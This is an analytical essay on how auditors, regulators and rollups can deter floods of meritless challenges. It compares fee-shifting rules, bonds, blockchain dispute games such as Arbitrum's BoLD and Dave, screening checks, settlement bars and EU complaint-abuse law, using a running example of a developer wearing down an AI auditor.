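Some plaintiffs clearly preferred the English rule. Among people injured in 1984 who sued the next year, filings jumped in August and September 1985, just before Florida returned to the American rule. Helland and Yoon think these plaintiffs were trying to ensure the English rule would cover them. A smaller rush to file came before the rule began in 1980, presumably from people who expected to do worse under it.

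### Patent fees that nobody pays

US patent law lets courts make the loser pay the winner's attorney fees only in "exceptional" cases. In *Octane Fitness v. ICON Health & Fitness* (2014), the Supreme Court made these awards easier to get. A case now qualifies if it stands out because a party's position was weak or because a party litigated unreasonably.

Motions for fees rose by 60% after the decision, and judges denied 55.5% of them, down from 62.9%, according to the law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon. Litigants had filed 93 such motions in 2012 and 109 in 2013, according to Davis, a reporter for Law360. These counts show that defendants and judges changed their behavior, but not whether plaintiffs brought fewer weak suits.

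A party that wins a fee award may also never collect it. In *Patent Fee-Shifting Often Leaves Prevailing Parties Unpaid*, Shartzer and Carrigan examined 82 fee awards against patent owners between June 2017 and June 2022. In 21 of the 58 cases whose outcome they could determine, or 36%, the patent owner neither paid nor settled, which left $12 million uncollected. Eighteen of those 21 cases involved firms that own patents but make no products. Such firms failed to pay 47% of the time, compared with 16% for companies that make products.

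Shartzer and Carrigan suggest that many of these firms are underfunded companies that investors set up to bring patent suits, so there is little for a winner to collect. In one case, a court ordered Max Sound to pay Google $820,000 in fees. Google later persuaded the court to make Max Sound's officers liable too, but the fees were still unpaid when Shartzer and Carrigan wrote. By then, a separate company had sued Google over the same patent.

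About 30% of fee motions in patent cases since 2014 have succeeded, by one estimate. If that rate also holds for motions against firms that make no products, a winning defendant who asks for fees has only about a 16% chance of getting anything (30% × 53%). The true figure could be higher or lower, since the 30% covers all patent cases.

### What the auditor could charge

In the earlier example, each challenge takes the auditor 10 hours to answer and brings the developer a net gain of $450. At $100 an hour, the answer costs her $1,000. If the developer might have to reimburse her, it will stop only when:

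*chance of paying × $1,000 > $450*

So the attacker's chance of having to pay must be more than 45% to deter the attack. Suppose the auditor can identify who filed the challenge 90% of the time, persuade a referee that it was frivolous 60% of the time, and collect the money 70% of the time. The attacker's chance of paying is then the product of the three, 38%, which is too low. Removing the need to show that the challenge was frivolous would raise the chance to 63%, which is enough, but it would also remove the test that protects honest challengers.

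Anonymous challengers, like many of those who report flaws to curl, are hard to bill. A developer could also have outsiders file on its behalf. If the challenger is abroad, the auditor may have to ask a foreign court to enforce the award, which is hardly worth doing for $1,000. An empty shell company could file all forty challenges and then close. Shartzer and Carrigan discuss a proposal to make litigants disclose their financial backers, so that winners know who else to pursue for costs.

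Even certain payment would not deter every nuisance challenge. A developer hiding a $1 million violation nets $4,950 from each challenge, so it would still profit after paying a $1,000 bill. On these numbers, full and certain reimbursement deters challenges only when the violation is worth less than $210,000. The bill would be negligible for a company protecting sales as large as ViroPharma's.

Reimbursement can still help by letting the auditor replace the lost time. If she is paid promptly and can hire someone equally good at $100 an hour, each payment buys back the 10 hours, and the file gets checked. The developer then loses its $500 gain from the challenge as well as the $1,000, so the chance of payment needed to deter it falls from 45% to 30%. For the $1 million violation, an 83% chance would be enough, whereas without the replacement hours even certain payment would not deter the developer.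 But an award that arrives a year later can't restore the checks she missed this quarter.

### Letting costs run one way

Fee-shifting can also protect only one side. Many US civil rights and consumer laws let a winning plaintiff recover legal fees but not a winning defendant. Katz describes a study by Schwab and Eisenberg of a 1976 law that introduced such a rule for suits over constitutional rights. They found little evidence that people filed more suits, even though one might expect the rule to attract more weak ones. They did find some evidence that plaintiffs won less often at trial.

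Article 21 of the EU's Digital Services Act does something similar for users of online platforms. A user who disagrees with a platform's decision to remove a post, or to leave up a post the user reported, can take the dispute to a certified independent body. The text of the article, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, sets out who pays:

- If the user wins, the platform pays the body's fees and the user's reasonable expenses.
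- If the platform wins, the user doesn't have to reimburse it, unless the body finds that the user "manifestly acted in bad faith".
- The user pays nothing to bring the dispute, or only a nominal fee.

In practice, the bodies usually charge the platform regardless of the outcome, according to the law firm Freshfields. A platform must also engage with them in good faith, although their decisions are not binding.

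This seems to invite nuisance complaints. CCIA Europe, the platforms' trade association, warned in its *Recommendations on out-of-court dispute settlement bodies* (2024) that excessive claims could overwhelm the system, and it proposed a small fee that users would get back if their claim was legitimate.

Early results give that warning only partial support. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports that one body, User Rights, received 8,749 cases and rejected 4,281 as inadmissible. About half of the rejected cases fell outside the scope of Article 21, which suggests confusion more than malice. User Rights found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of the proceedings it concluded.

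That figure overstates how often users were right, because User Rights often ruled for them when the platform had not supplied the disputed content. Eder and Russo also work for User Rights, so they have an interest in showing that the system works. But at another body, Appeals Centre Europe, users won 59% of about 3,000 decisions in which it could review the content. Users would be unlikely to win that often if most complaints were baseless. Few users have anything to gain from wasting a large platform's time, which may also help keep baseless complaints down.

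### A small auditor and a large developer

Applying Article 21 unchanged to audits would be a mistake. It spares challengers from costs because they are usually individuals facing a large company. When a large developer challenges a small auditor's findings, the same rule would protect the stronger side.

Ordinary two-way fee-shifting could also hurt the auditor. If the earlier research group, with $400,000 in the bank, had a 95% chance of winning a lawsuit on which the developer spent $2 million, the English rule would give the group a 5% chance of owing that $2 million, which would bankrupt it. If the developer lost, it could easily pay the group's costs. A small organization has good reason to care about the worst result as well as the average one, so it might drop a sound finding to avoid that risk.

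It would be better if normally only the developer had to pay the other side's costs. The developer would pay the auditor's costs for each objection that failed, while the auditor would owe nothing when an objection succeeded, unless she had acted in bad faith. California's anti-SLAPP law already favors critics in a similar way when they defeat a lawsuit early.

A loser-pays rule would suit an audit contract, because the developer's identity is known and it already pays the auditor. Katz notes that parties in the United States can generally agree to fee-shifting by contract. The contract could charge the developer for every failed objection, which would avoid arguments about which ones were frivolous. Somebody other than the auditor should decide which objections fail, since she would otherwise earn $1,000 each time she rejected one. A fixed price for answering each objection would remove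 her incentive to spend longer on it than necessary.

The charge would still discourage some honest objections. A small developer with a 40% chance of being right would pay an average of $600 per objection, perhaps more than it could afford. The contract could make the first five objections free. An attacker could use that allowance too, but in the main example it would gain only $2,250 from five objections, compared with $18,000 from forty.

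Charging members of the public who complain to a regulator is much harder to justify. Many of the people who used chatbots to write to Ireland's Data Protection Commission probably believed they were right, so the threat of having to pay might not have stopped them. It could also have stopped people with sound complaints who could not afford to pay if they lost.

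## How large must a bond be, and whom does it shut out?

A bond must exceed the attacker's gain from a challenge divided by the attacker's chance of forfeiting the bond. It shuts out honest challengers who can't raise the money and discourages those who fear that the referee will get their case wrong.

A bond is a deposit that the challenger gets back if the challenge proves sound, whereas a fee is never returned. In the auditor example, each baseless challenge nets the developer $450. A fee of slightly more than $450 would stop the attack, but an honest challenger would pay it too. A bond large enough to stop the attack would cost the honest challenger less on average than the fee, as long as the referee makes attackers forfeit it more often than honest challengers.

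If baseless challengers forfeit the bond half the time, the bond must be more than $900 ($450 ÷ 50%). If the referee also wrongly takes the bond from 10% of sound challengers, a sound challenger would lose $90 on average, a fifth of the fee. With a better referee that made 90% of baseless challengers forfeit, a $500 bond would be enough, and a sound challenger would lose $50 on average at the same 10% error rate.

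A bond also avoids the two main weaknesses of a loser-pays rule, because nobody has to identify the challenger or collect the money afterward. In the earlier example, anonymous and insolvent challengers cut the chance of payment from 60% to 38%. The chance stays at 60% with a bond, so a $750 bond is enough.

The right bond size depends on the attacker's gain, which the auditor usually can't see. A developer hiding a $1 million violation nets $4,950 from each challenge. At a 50% chance of forfeiture, the bond would have to be $9,900 to offset that gain, and a challenger with a sound objection would lose $990 on average. The bond can need to be much larger when the attacker gains from delay. If one day's delay is worth $800,000, roughly ViroPharma's daily sales of Vancocin, the bond would have to be $1.6 million. Publishing the finding with the objection attached would be cheaper, because the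 developer would then gain nothing by waiting.

### Dispute games on blockchains

Blockchain engineers have probably worked out the cost of nuisance attacks in more detail than anyone else, because their systems let anonymous strangers make claims about billions of dollars. A rollup processes transactions outside a main blockchain, usually Ethereum, and reports the results to it. Ethereum does not redo the work. Anyone who puts up a bond may post a claim about the result, and others have about a week to post a competing claim. If nobody does, Ethereum accepts the first claim even if it is false, which could let its author take other people's money.

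Two conflicting claims lead to a dispute game:

1. Each side commits to a record of the whole computation.
2. The two sides repeatedly halve the disputed part until they find the first step on which they disagree. Twenty-six halvings are enough to find one step among 67 million.
3. Ethereum checks that step and rejects the claim that got it wrong.

The honest side wins if it keeps answering, but an attacker can post many false claims under different names, and the honest side has to defeat them all. Donno (2024), in *Fraud proofs war*, calls this an exhaustion attack, in which the attacker tries to win by making the defenders run out of money first. Even an attacker who expects to lose can delay everyone's withdrawals.

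The design paper for one such game, *BoLD* (2024), sets two goals for resisting exhaustion. The attacker should have to commit far more resources than the honest side, and honest people should be able to pool theirs.

### Arbitrum's bonds

Arbitrum One, a large rollup, uses BoLD. According to Arbitrum's documentation, posting a claim requires a bond of 3,600 ETH (ether, Ethereum's currency). Any dispute then goes through successively finer levels of detail, which require further bonds of 555 and 79 ETH. At the October 2024 prices in the documentation, the three bonds were worth about $9.2 million, $1.4 million and $200,000.

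Arbitrum based the largest bond, 3,600 ETH, on the cost of delay, because a dispute can hold up every pending withdrawal for an extra week. The rollup held about $3.4 billion. If everyone wanted to withdraw at once and could earn 5% a year elsewhere, a week's delay would cost them $3.27 million. The bond was worth nearly three times that.

With these bonds, Arbitrum calculates that an attacker has to spend $6.46 for every dollar the defenders spend. Raising this cost ratio is expensive because of the levels. An attacker who posts ten bonds at one level can force the honest side to post ten at the next level down, without posting any there. Each bond therefore has to be several times as large as the one below it, and Arbitrum's are about 6.5 and 7 times as large.

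Arbitrum estimates that a ratio of 1,000 would require a bond of 1 million ETH, or $2.56 billion. Each bond would have to be 1,000 times the previous one, so even if the smallest were only 1 ETH, the next would be 1,000 ETH and the largest 1 million.

Arbitrum's *BoLD FAQ* gives conflicting figures. One answer lists 1,110 ETH in challenge bonds and a ratio of 10, while another lists the current bonds of 555 and 79 ETH. An update to *AIP*, the proposal that introduced the system, explains that its designers reduced the number of levels from four to three and replaced challenge bonds of 1,000, 100 and 10 ETH with the current two, but left the 3,600 ETH bond unchanged. *Arbitrum One*, a page on the independent rollup tracker L2BEAT, showed bonds of 3,600, 555 and 79 ETH in October 2026.

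L2BEAT also warns that an attacker who exhausts the defenders' funds could steal funds. At a ratio of 6.46, the defenders would need about 464,000 ETH, or $1.2 billion at the 2024 price, to defeat an attacker who has 3 million ETH. They would get their bonds back after winning, but they would need the money up front.

### The bond that makes defense cheapest

A dispute game with only one level can have a much better ratio. Shoup, in *Fraud Proof Protocols*, analyzes a version of BoLD in which a cryptographic proof settles the last step, so that the finer levels are unnecessary. Let T be the attacker's budget, B the bond, and P the defender's cost of fighting one false claim. The attacker can afford at most T/B false claims, so the defender needs at most:

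*C = (T/B)P + B*

The first term is the cost of fighting all the false claims, and the second is the defender's own bond. Raising the bond reduces the first but increases the second. The total is smallest when its derivative with respect to B, 1 − TP/B², is zero, which gives B = √(TP). Both terms then equal √(TP), so the defender needs 2√(TP) in total.

Shoup uses an attacker budget of 3 million ETH and a cost of 1.3 ETH per dispute. The table shows how the total changes with the bond.

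| Bond (ETH) | Fighting false claims (ETH) | Total the defender needs (ETH) | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 39,000 | 39,100 | 77 |
| 500 | 7,800 | 8,300 | 361 |
| 2,000 | 1,950 | 3,950 | 759 |
| 10,000 | 390 | 10,390 | 289 |

The best bond is about 2,000 ETH, and the defender needs about 4,000 ETH in total. A bond five times larger would make defense more than twice as expensive. The defender's costs grow with the square root of the attacker's budget, so an attacker who quadruples the budget only doubles those costs.

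Choosing the best fixed bond requires guessing the attacker's budget, which rising bonds avoid. The first claim requires a bond of P, the second 2P, the third 3P, and so on. An attacker who posts N claims pays about N²P/2, while an honest defender who comes last posts a bond of about NP and spends another NP on fighting the claims. With Shoup's numbers, the attacker can afford about 2,150 claims and the defender needs about 5,600 ETH, about 40% more than with the best fixed bond. When there is no attack, though, a claim requires a bond of only 1.3 ETH.

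An honest latecomer would have to post about 2,800 ETH because of someone else's claims. Rollups can't avoid this by counting each person's claims separately, since an attacker can use many names. An audit contract could use separate counts because the developer is known. If the bond started at $50 and rose by $50 with each objection, and each bond had a 50% chance of being forfeited, the developer in the main example would stop at about seventeen objections. Its gain would fall from $18,000 to about $3,800. A developer with three sound objections would post $300 in total and lose $30 on average if the referee were wrong 10% of the time, compared with an average loss of $270 if each bond were $900.

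The defender can also stop fighting claims one by one and prove the whole result at once with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic certificate that lets a computer quickly confirm a long computation is correct. Shoup estimates that proving an hour of Arbitrum's activity would cost at most 0.8 ETH. With a cheaper way of handling single disputes, the defender would fight up to about ten false claims separately, then switch to the full proof. The bond could be 0.16 ETH, and the defender would never need more than about 1.8 ETH, however many false claims the attacker posted.

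Proving every hour's activity, disputed or not, could cost about $14 million a year at Shoup's April 2025 prices, so it makes sense to wait for a dispute. In *The Interactive Fraud Proof Straw Man*, Coutinho and Teixeira (2025) list Eclipse, BOB, SOON and MegaETH among the projects that use a single proof to refute a false claim, but they question whether such proofs have made step-by-step disputes obsolete.

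An auditor's closest equivalent would be to have an outside laboratory rerun all the tests. If that cost $15,000, it could replace $40,000 of work on forty objections to the results. But it would not answer objections to a definition or to a tester's qualifications.

### Cheap defense or a quick decision

Dave, a competing protocol, reduces the burden of defense by making false claims compete with one another. *Dave* (Nehab, Coutinho de Paula and Teixeira, 2024) describes a tournament in which each round sorts the remaining claims into small groups, and claims compete only within their group. A claim is eliminated after failing to win its group a set number of times. The honest defender therefore never faces more than a few opponents at once, and the number of rounds grows only logarithmically with the number of claims.

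Nehab and colleagues compare what an honest defender would need against an attacker who spends 3 million ETH.

| | Bond (ETH) | Other costs (ETH) | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dave | 3 | 7 | 5 weeks |
| BoLD with one level | 1,000 | 3,000 | 1 week |
| BoLD with three levels | 3,600 | 461,539 | 1 week |

Dave's designers argue that BoLD's high bonds exclude independent defenders, whereas almost anyone could raise 10 ETH. They have an interest in the comparison, but Shoup, who published his analysis on Arbitrum's research forum, gets the same total of about 4,000 ETH for BoLD with one level.

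Shoup objects that Dave is easy to delay. One false claim, at a cost of 3 ETH, would delay withdrawals by 1.75 days. If people were trying to withdraw all of the 1 million ETH then in Arbitrum One, they would lose about 200 ETH in interest. When a reader asked about more typical conditions, Shoup calculated a loss of 1.4 ETH at the usual rate of withdrawals, but 24 ETH if the attacker targeted a single withdrawal of 100,000 ETH. So a 3 ETH bond would cover the loss on an ordinary day but not from a well-timed attack.

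*BATTLE for Bitcoin* (2025) proposes a compromise that pays for each round with the winnings from the previous one. The honest side can then fight about twice as many opponents in each round as in the last without raising its own bond. An auditor could similarly use the bonds from the first ten failed objections to hire help with the next twenty.

Longer deadlines also help the defender. An attacker might bribe the people who assemble Ethereum's blocks to leave out the defender's messages until time runs out. *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (Berger, Felten and colleagues, 2025) shows that, in the simplest case, the attacker needs at least (*r* − *n* + 1)/*n* times the defender's budget to stop the defender from getting *n* messages into *r* blocks. A week has about 50,400 blocks. If the defender has to send 50 messages in that time, the attacker needs about 1,000 times as much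 money, because it has to outbid the defender in almost every block while the defender has to succeed only 50 times.

A long deadline would similarly make it harder to overwhelm an auditor with a burst of objections, but it would also help a developer that wants delay.

### Winning a dispute and losing money

A defender can get its bond back and still lose money. *Hollow Victory* (Lee, 2025) models a rollup in which whoever posts a false claim forfeits a deposit, and the first person to refute the claim gets most of the money. The attacker can use a second account to refute its own claim. If the winner gets 90% of a $10,000 deposit, the attacker loses only $1,000 and the honest defenders get nothing for their work.

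The attacker could also auction the right to win first. The prize is worth nearly the same to everyone, so the winning bid is close to its full value. If *n* bidders' valuations are spread evenly over a range of width μ, and taking part costs each of them *c*, the winner's average profit is μ/(*n* + 1) − *c*. With nine bidders, a range of $100 and a cost of $20, the winner loses $10 on average and the others lose $20 each. The attacker recovers most of its deposit from the winning bid and loses about $1,020.

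A larger reward makes this worse. If the winner got the whole deposit, the attacker in this example would lose only about $20. These results come from a theoretical model, but Arbitrum's rules address the same problem. Arbitrum proposes to pay defenders only 1% of the confiscated bonds, partly because an attacker could sometimes profit by posting the honest bonds itself. It plans to reimburse defenders' transaction costs and expects people with money on the rollup to defend it. *Looking for Attention* (2025) points out that this kind of system still depends on at least one honest checker who is watching and has enough reason to act.

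Lee suggests holding the reward until every challenge to the claim is finished, or having challengers submit their decisions in coded form and reveal them later, so that nobody can copy them. A follow-up, *(Im)possibility of Incentive Design for Challenge-based Blockchain Protocols* (Lee, Nguyen and Lee, 2025), finds that if only one challenger can win and somebody auctions priority, no reward can guarantee that honest challengers break even. With a fair random order, the reward must grow with the number of challengers, which eventually becomes impossible.

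Sharing the reward among all successful challengers works better. For example, if ten challengers each spend up to $100 and the deposit is $10,000, together they need at least 10% of it to cover their costs. If up to half of them are secretly working for the attacker, paying out no more than 80% ensures that the attacker loses at least $6,000. Any payout between 10% and 80% of the deposit meets both goals, and the system destroys the rest.

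An audit contract that gave forfeited bonds to whoever rebutted an objection would have the same weakness, because the developer could have a friendly firm rebut it. Paying a fixed price for each rebuttal and putting the rest of the bond in a public fund would be safer.

### An audit has no perfect referee

Arbitrum can guarantee that honest parties get their bonds back because every computer that processes the same transactions correctly gets the same result. AI audits have no way to settle disputes that is always right. Two experts might disagree about whether a model's answer was dangerous, and checking one small step of the argument might not resolve the disagreement.

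A referee's mistakes limit how large a bond can reasonably be. With a perfect referee, raising the bond from $900 to $9,000 only ties up more of an honest challenger's money, which at 8% a year costs $180 a quarter instead of $18. If the referee wrongly takes the bonds of 10% of honest challengers, the increase also raises their average loss from $90 to $900. Bonds as large as those on rollups would therefore be unfair in most audits, even if every honest challenger could afford them.

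Shoup's formula gives a reason to limit the bond because the defender has to post one too. An auditor who posts no bond has no such reason. A higher bond would only reduce her workload, while honest challengers would bear the cost, so someone else should set the amount.

Some audit disputes have a clear answer, such as whether a model gave a particular response to a test. If the auditor keeps complete logs, a referee can check them and will rarely make a mistake. A contract could require a large bond for these disputes and a small one, or none, for disputes about judgment. The developer would then have a reason to present every objection as a matter of judgment, so the referee would have to decide which kind each one was.

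### People who cannot pay

Even a fair bond excludes people who can't afford it. Arbitrum's backers worried that nobody would post the first honest claim. In August 2024 the Arbitrum Foundation asked the organization that governs the rollup for 4,234 ETH to cover one set of bonds, according to chvax.eth's *Funds to bootstrap the first BoLD validator*. It also asked for 900 ETH to pay transaction costs and to compensate others who tied up money in bonds.

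Choosing a bond size is harder for small systems. A 3,600 ETH bond would have been worth about a fifth of the roughly $46 million held on Arbitrum Nova, a smaller rollup, when Arbitrum made the comparison. Few people would have had a reason to risk that much, but a lower bond would have made delay attacks cheap. Arbitrum recommended keeping Nova's list of approved participants. A small audit program might similarly do better to accept challenges only from known people than from anyone with enough money.

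The curl project has considered charging for vulnerability reports. In August 2025, Stenberg wrote on the project's mailing list (curl, 2025) that a contract or deposit was a possible third step if changing platforms and ending the bounty did not help enough. He later decided against charging for the time being because taking money from people in many countries is complicated, refunds and disputed payments create more work, and a charge would keep out some people who have found real flaws.

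The third reason matters most for oversight, and curl's figures support it. If curl had kept the deposit of everyone without a confirmed vulnerability in spring 2026, about 85% of reporters would have lost their money, and about half of those had found an ordinary bug. It would be fairer to keep deposits only from people who had plainly not checked their reports, but the maintainers would then have to judge how careful each person had been.

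A pool can help people who have a sound challenge but no money for a bond. With BoLD, anyone can set up a pool for a particular claim, and others can check the claim on their own computers before contributing. Supporters of an audit challenge could seldom check it so easily and would have to trust somebody's judgment. A foundation could run a pool for outside researchers. If it backed 100 sound challenges a year with $900 bonds and the referee wrongly took 10% of the bonds, it would lose $9,000 a year. If each case took a month, it would need only about $7,500 in bonds at a time. A company could finance such a pool to harass a competitor, so the foundation should disclose its donors.

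Waiving the bond is simpler for members of the public, who often stand to gain only an answer from a complaint. An attacker could exploit the waiver by recruiting people to file on its behalf. If each person gets one free challenge a quarter, the developer in the main example would do this only if recruiting each person cost less than $450. The waiver is therefore safer where the overseer can verify identities and riskier on channels that accept pseudonyms, such as curl's.

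A rule could also require bonds only from large companies. The EU's anti-SLAPP directive already lets courts make a claimant put up money for the defendant's costs. Under an audit contract, the developer could post a bond with each objection, while outside researchers and users posted nothing. The auditor could still be flooded with free complaints, but the developer, which has the most to gain from wearing her down, would risk losing money if it tried.

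## Can weak challenges be filtered out cheaply enough?

Filters can sometimes keep the effort of handling weak challenges low enough, but they usually reduce an attacker's gain without eliminating it. Rejecting a challenge still takes somebody's time, and an attacker can respond by sending more.

Screening means giving every challenge a quick first check and fully reviewing only those that pass. Suppose the auditor's check takes an hour and catches 80% of meritless challenges, and the rest take another 10 hours each to answer. A meritless challenge then takes her 3 hours on average (1 + 20% × 10) instead of 10. Wasting those 3 hours is worth $150 to a developer hiding a $100,000 violation, and a challenge costs $50 to make, so screening cuts the developer's net gain per challenge from $450 to $100.

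Forty challenges then bring the developer $4,000 instead of $18,000, but by filing 333 it could use up all of the auditor's 1,000 hours and net $33,300. Improving the check's accuracy alone would not make the developer lose money, because each hour the auditor loses is worth $50 to the developer and a challenge also costs $50. Even if a one-hour check never missed, the developer would break even. A faster check could stop the attack. If it took six minutes and caught 95% of weak challenges, the auditor would lose an average of 36 minutes per challenge, and the developer would lose $20 on each one.

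The one-hour check is more useful alongside a bond. If baseless challengers forfeit the bond half the time, it has to exceed $200 with the check, instead of $900 without it. If a referee wrongly took the bonds of 10% of sound challengers, sound challengers would lose an average of $20 each, down from $90.

### Sound challenges that fail the check

A quick check will also reject some sound challenges. The assumptions behind the table are that the check rejects 10% of sound challenges, the auditor receives 50 challenges a quarter, and a full answer always takes 10 hours.

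| Meritless challenges | Sound challenges | Hours without the check | Hours with the check | Sound challenges rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 500 | 220 | 1 |
| 25 | 25 | 500 | 325 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 45 | 500 | 465 | 4.5 |

In the last row, the check saves 35 hours only because the auditor rejects challenges she should have answered, which spares her 45 hours of work. Without those mistakes, the check would take 10 hours more than it saved. If time saved by such mistakes isn't counted, the check saves time only when more than one challenge in eight is meritless.

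How strict a filter should be can also change quickly. In 2025 fewer than 5% of the reports to curl were real vulnerabilities, so a strict filter would probably have discarded little of value. By spring 2026 more than half of the reports described either a vulnerability or an ordinary bug, and the same filter could have discarded many useful reports.

Appeals would reverse some mistaken rulings against sound challenges, but attackers could appeal too. An appeal that takes the auditor 10 hours is worth $500 to the developer, so if the appellant has a 50% chance of forfeiting a separate appeal bond, that bond would have to be more than $1,000 to deter attackers. Sound challengers would lose only about $10 each on average, since 10% of them would have to appeal and 10% of those would lose the bond. But some could not raise $1,000 and would have to accept the mistaken ruling.

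### Reviewing a claim before anyone can settle it

Kozel and Rosenberg (2004), in *Solving the Nuisance-Value Settlement Problem*, proposed a compulsory check on lawsuits before they settle. Once a lawsuit had begun, courts would not enforce any settlement made before a party had submitted the claim for summary judgment, in which a US judge can end a claim without a trial when there is nothing for a trial to decide.

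In one example, it costs a plaintiff $100 to file a baseless $1,000 claim, and it would cost the defendant $500 to defeat it on summary judgment. Normally she would pay up to $500 to settle. Under the proposal, she has to spend the $500 before she can make a binding deal, and by then she is about to win and has no reason to pay. The plaintiff can foresee this, so he doesn't file.

The two sides might try to get around the rule. Suppose a proper motion for summary judgment costs the defendant $10,000. She could instead file a deliberately weak one for $2,500 and secretly agree to pay the plaintiff $7,000 afterward, which would save her $500. But no court would enforce that agreement. If defeating the claim at trial would cost her another $20,000, the plaintiff could wait until her weak motion had failed and then demand up to $20,000. Kozel and Rosenberg expect her to anticipate this and file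 a proper motion.

The rule covers weak defenses as well as weak claims. That could help a regulator that brings a case against a developer, because the regulator would no longer be tempted to accept a smaller penalty just to avoid the cost of answering a baseless defense. Honest parties would have to prepare a motion before settling, but Kozel and Rosenberg argue that the parties' lawyers have usually done most of the work already.

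They acknowledge that the rule may not deter a plaintiff with another motive, such as harming the defendant. A developer trying to wear down an auditor has such a motive. If the auditor had to answer all forty objections before she could make any concession, she would be doing what the developer wanted.

### Letting the defendant bar settlement

*A Solution to the Problem of Nuisance Suits* (Rosenberg and Shavell 2004, journal version 2006) proposes letting the defendant choose to have courts refuse to enforce any settlement of the case. In Rosenberg and Shavell's 1985 example, a defendant who did so would then pay for a defense, and the plaintiff would drop the claim because a trial would cost him more than he could expect to win. Knowing this, he would never file.

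A defendant would have no reason to bar settlement with a plaintiff who was willing to go to trial, since that would only force a trial. The option therefore seems not to affect strong cases, but Sichelman (2008), in *Why Barring Settlement Bars Legitimate Suits*, objects that a plaintiff may be unwilling to go to trial even with an excellent case. He imagines a musician who loses $45,000 because a website sold pirated copies of her songs. She is virtually certain to win, but a lawsuit would cost each side $50,000. Under the ordinary rules, the website would settle for about $50,000. If it could bar settlement, she would get nothing, because suing would cost her more than she could win.

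The option to bar settlement also fails to stop some very weak claims. If a plaintiff has a 0.5% chance of winning $1 billion and a trial costs him $4 million, he can expect to gain $1 million from the trial, so he would sue even if he couldn't settle.

Sichelman adds that the two sides could hide a payment in an unrelated contract. He does not rule out that the option would work better than existing remedies such as fee-shifting, but thinks it would be "folly" to adopt it without more evidence. In *Settlement of Litigation May Increase or Decrease Deterrence and Social Welfare*, Shavell (2026) concludes that settlement in general can strengthen or weaken the deterrence of misconduct, so a rule that prevents settlement could also do either.

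Banning deals seems more promising for audits than for lawsuits. An audit contract could forbid the auditor to trade away a finding while still requiring her to correct mistakes. A small developer with a sound objection could then get a correction without a long dispute, whereas Sichelman's musician needs a settlement to get anything. The ban would protect the public from bad concessions, but the auditor would still have to answer the objections.

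### What the law lets regulators refuse

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, lets a regulator charge a fee for complaints that are "manifestly unfounded or excessive", or refuse to act on them. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) considered how far this power goes in a case about an Austrian man who had sent 77 complaints in about 20 months, each against a different organization. He also phoned the Austrian authority regularly with additional facts and requests. In April 2020 the authority refused to act on one of the complaints because he had sent so many.

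In *Österreichische Datenschutzbehörde v F R* (2025), the CJEU held that the authority must show that the person had an abusive intention, which the number of complaints alone does not establish. A large number of complaints about organizations with which the person has no connection could be a sign of abuse if other evidence, such as the content of the complaints, also suggests an attempt to paralyze the authority. Someone whose rights many companies have ignored might have good reason to complain many times.

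The CJEU also rejected the argument that one person's complaints take resources away from other people's complaints. Governments have to give their regulators enough resources to handle all the complaints they receive. This protects honest complainants, but it will not help an overloaded regulator until the government provides those resources.

Proving abuse also takes a lot of work. The Austrian authority was still defending its refusal of a single complaint nearly five years later, and the CJEU sent the question of the man's intention back to the Austrian courts. Answering the complaint would almost certainly have taken less work. A regulator may still want to win such a case as a warning to others, but it doesn't have the resources to do this often.

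The Austrian data protection authority had been limiting people to two complaints a month, according to *Austrian data protection authority slammed by CJEU* (2025) by noyb, a privacy campaign group that opposed the limit. Such a limit takes little work to apply because nobody has to judge the complaints, but after the CJEU's ruling, an EU data protection authority cannot refuse complaints solely because a person has filed too many.

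Past behavior can still count as evidence. The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-526/24* (2026) concerned a man who signed up for a German optician's newsletter, asked thirteen days later what data it held about him, and claimed at least €1,000 when it refused to answer. The company said he did this systematically. The CJEU held that a company can refuse even a first request if it shows that the person made it only to create a claim for compensation. It also held that a public record of similar requests and claims can help prove this. A German court still had to decide whether this man had done so.

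Online platforms have a simpler test. Under Article 23 of the EU's Digital Services Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Due diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, a platform must warn anyone who frequently submits manifestly unfounded complaints, and then stop processing their complaints for a reasonable period. The platform must judge each case individually, but it doesn't have to show abusive intent. An audit contract could adopt a similar rule, which would catch careless challengers as well as malicious ones. However, a developer could avoid it by raising objections that are weak but arguable.

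Both laws address the conduct of a single complainant, so they are little help to Ireland's Data Protection Commission if thousands of people each send it one long, sincere complaint.

### What governments have done about flooding

Schmitz and colleagues recorded how governments responded in their 84 cases of surging demand linked to AI. Governments introduced new AI tools in 21 cases (25%), added friction for applicants in 14 (17%) and redesigned services in 13 (15%). The redesigns were all small. For example, South Korea introduced a way to check that the case numbers in court filings were genuine.

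Friction includes fees, limits on access and in-person appointments. It is popular because officials can introduce it quickly, while a major redesign can take years. Japanese authorities used internet addresses to block some comments on energy policy, and Australia considered bringing back fees for freedom-of-information requests.

Schmitz and colleagues warn that friction puts off poorer people and those less comfortable with technology more than others. It may also do little to stop a determined attacker. A new form that takes an hour to complete would deter a complainant without AI more than a developer whose AI agent can fill it in for a few cents. Schmitz and colleagues did not measure whether any of the responses worked.

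A better form of friction is to require something that an honest challenger already has. Someone who has found a software flaw can usually supply a script that reproduces it, and a developer with a real objection to a test result can point to the log entry that is wrong. A program can check some of this evidence in seconds. Naito cites an estimate that about one in twenty papers accepted at two computer science conferences in 2025 had at least two references probably invented by AI. Looking up each reference automatically would have caught many of them. But outsiders often lack access to the logs that would prove their point, so an overseer should not demand the same evidence from them as from the developer.

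### Limits on the number of challenges

Capping submissions takes even less work, because nobody has to read anything. According to Naito, arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, limited each person to two submissions a month in 2026. A year earlier, its computer science section began requiring review and position papers to pass peer review before being posted, because it was receiving far more of them, which it attributed largely to AI-assisted writing.

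A cap on submissions per person does not limit the total, because more people can submit. If 500 people send one paper each one month and 1,000 do the next, the total doubles without anyone reaching a limit of two. A cap may also face a legal challenge. In 2007 the US patent office adopted a rule limiting how many claims (statements of what a patent covers) an applicant was automatically entitled to make. Opponents challenged the rule in court, and the office had dropped it by 2009.

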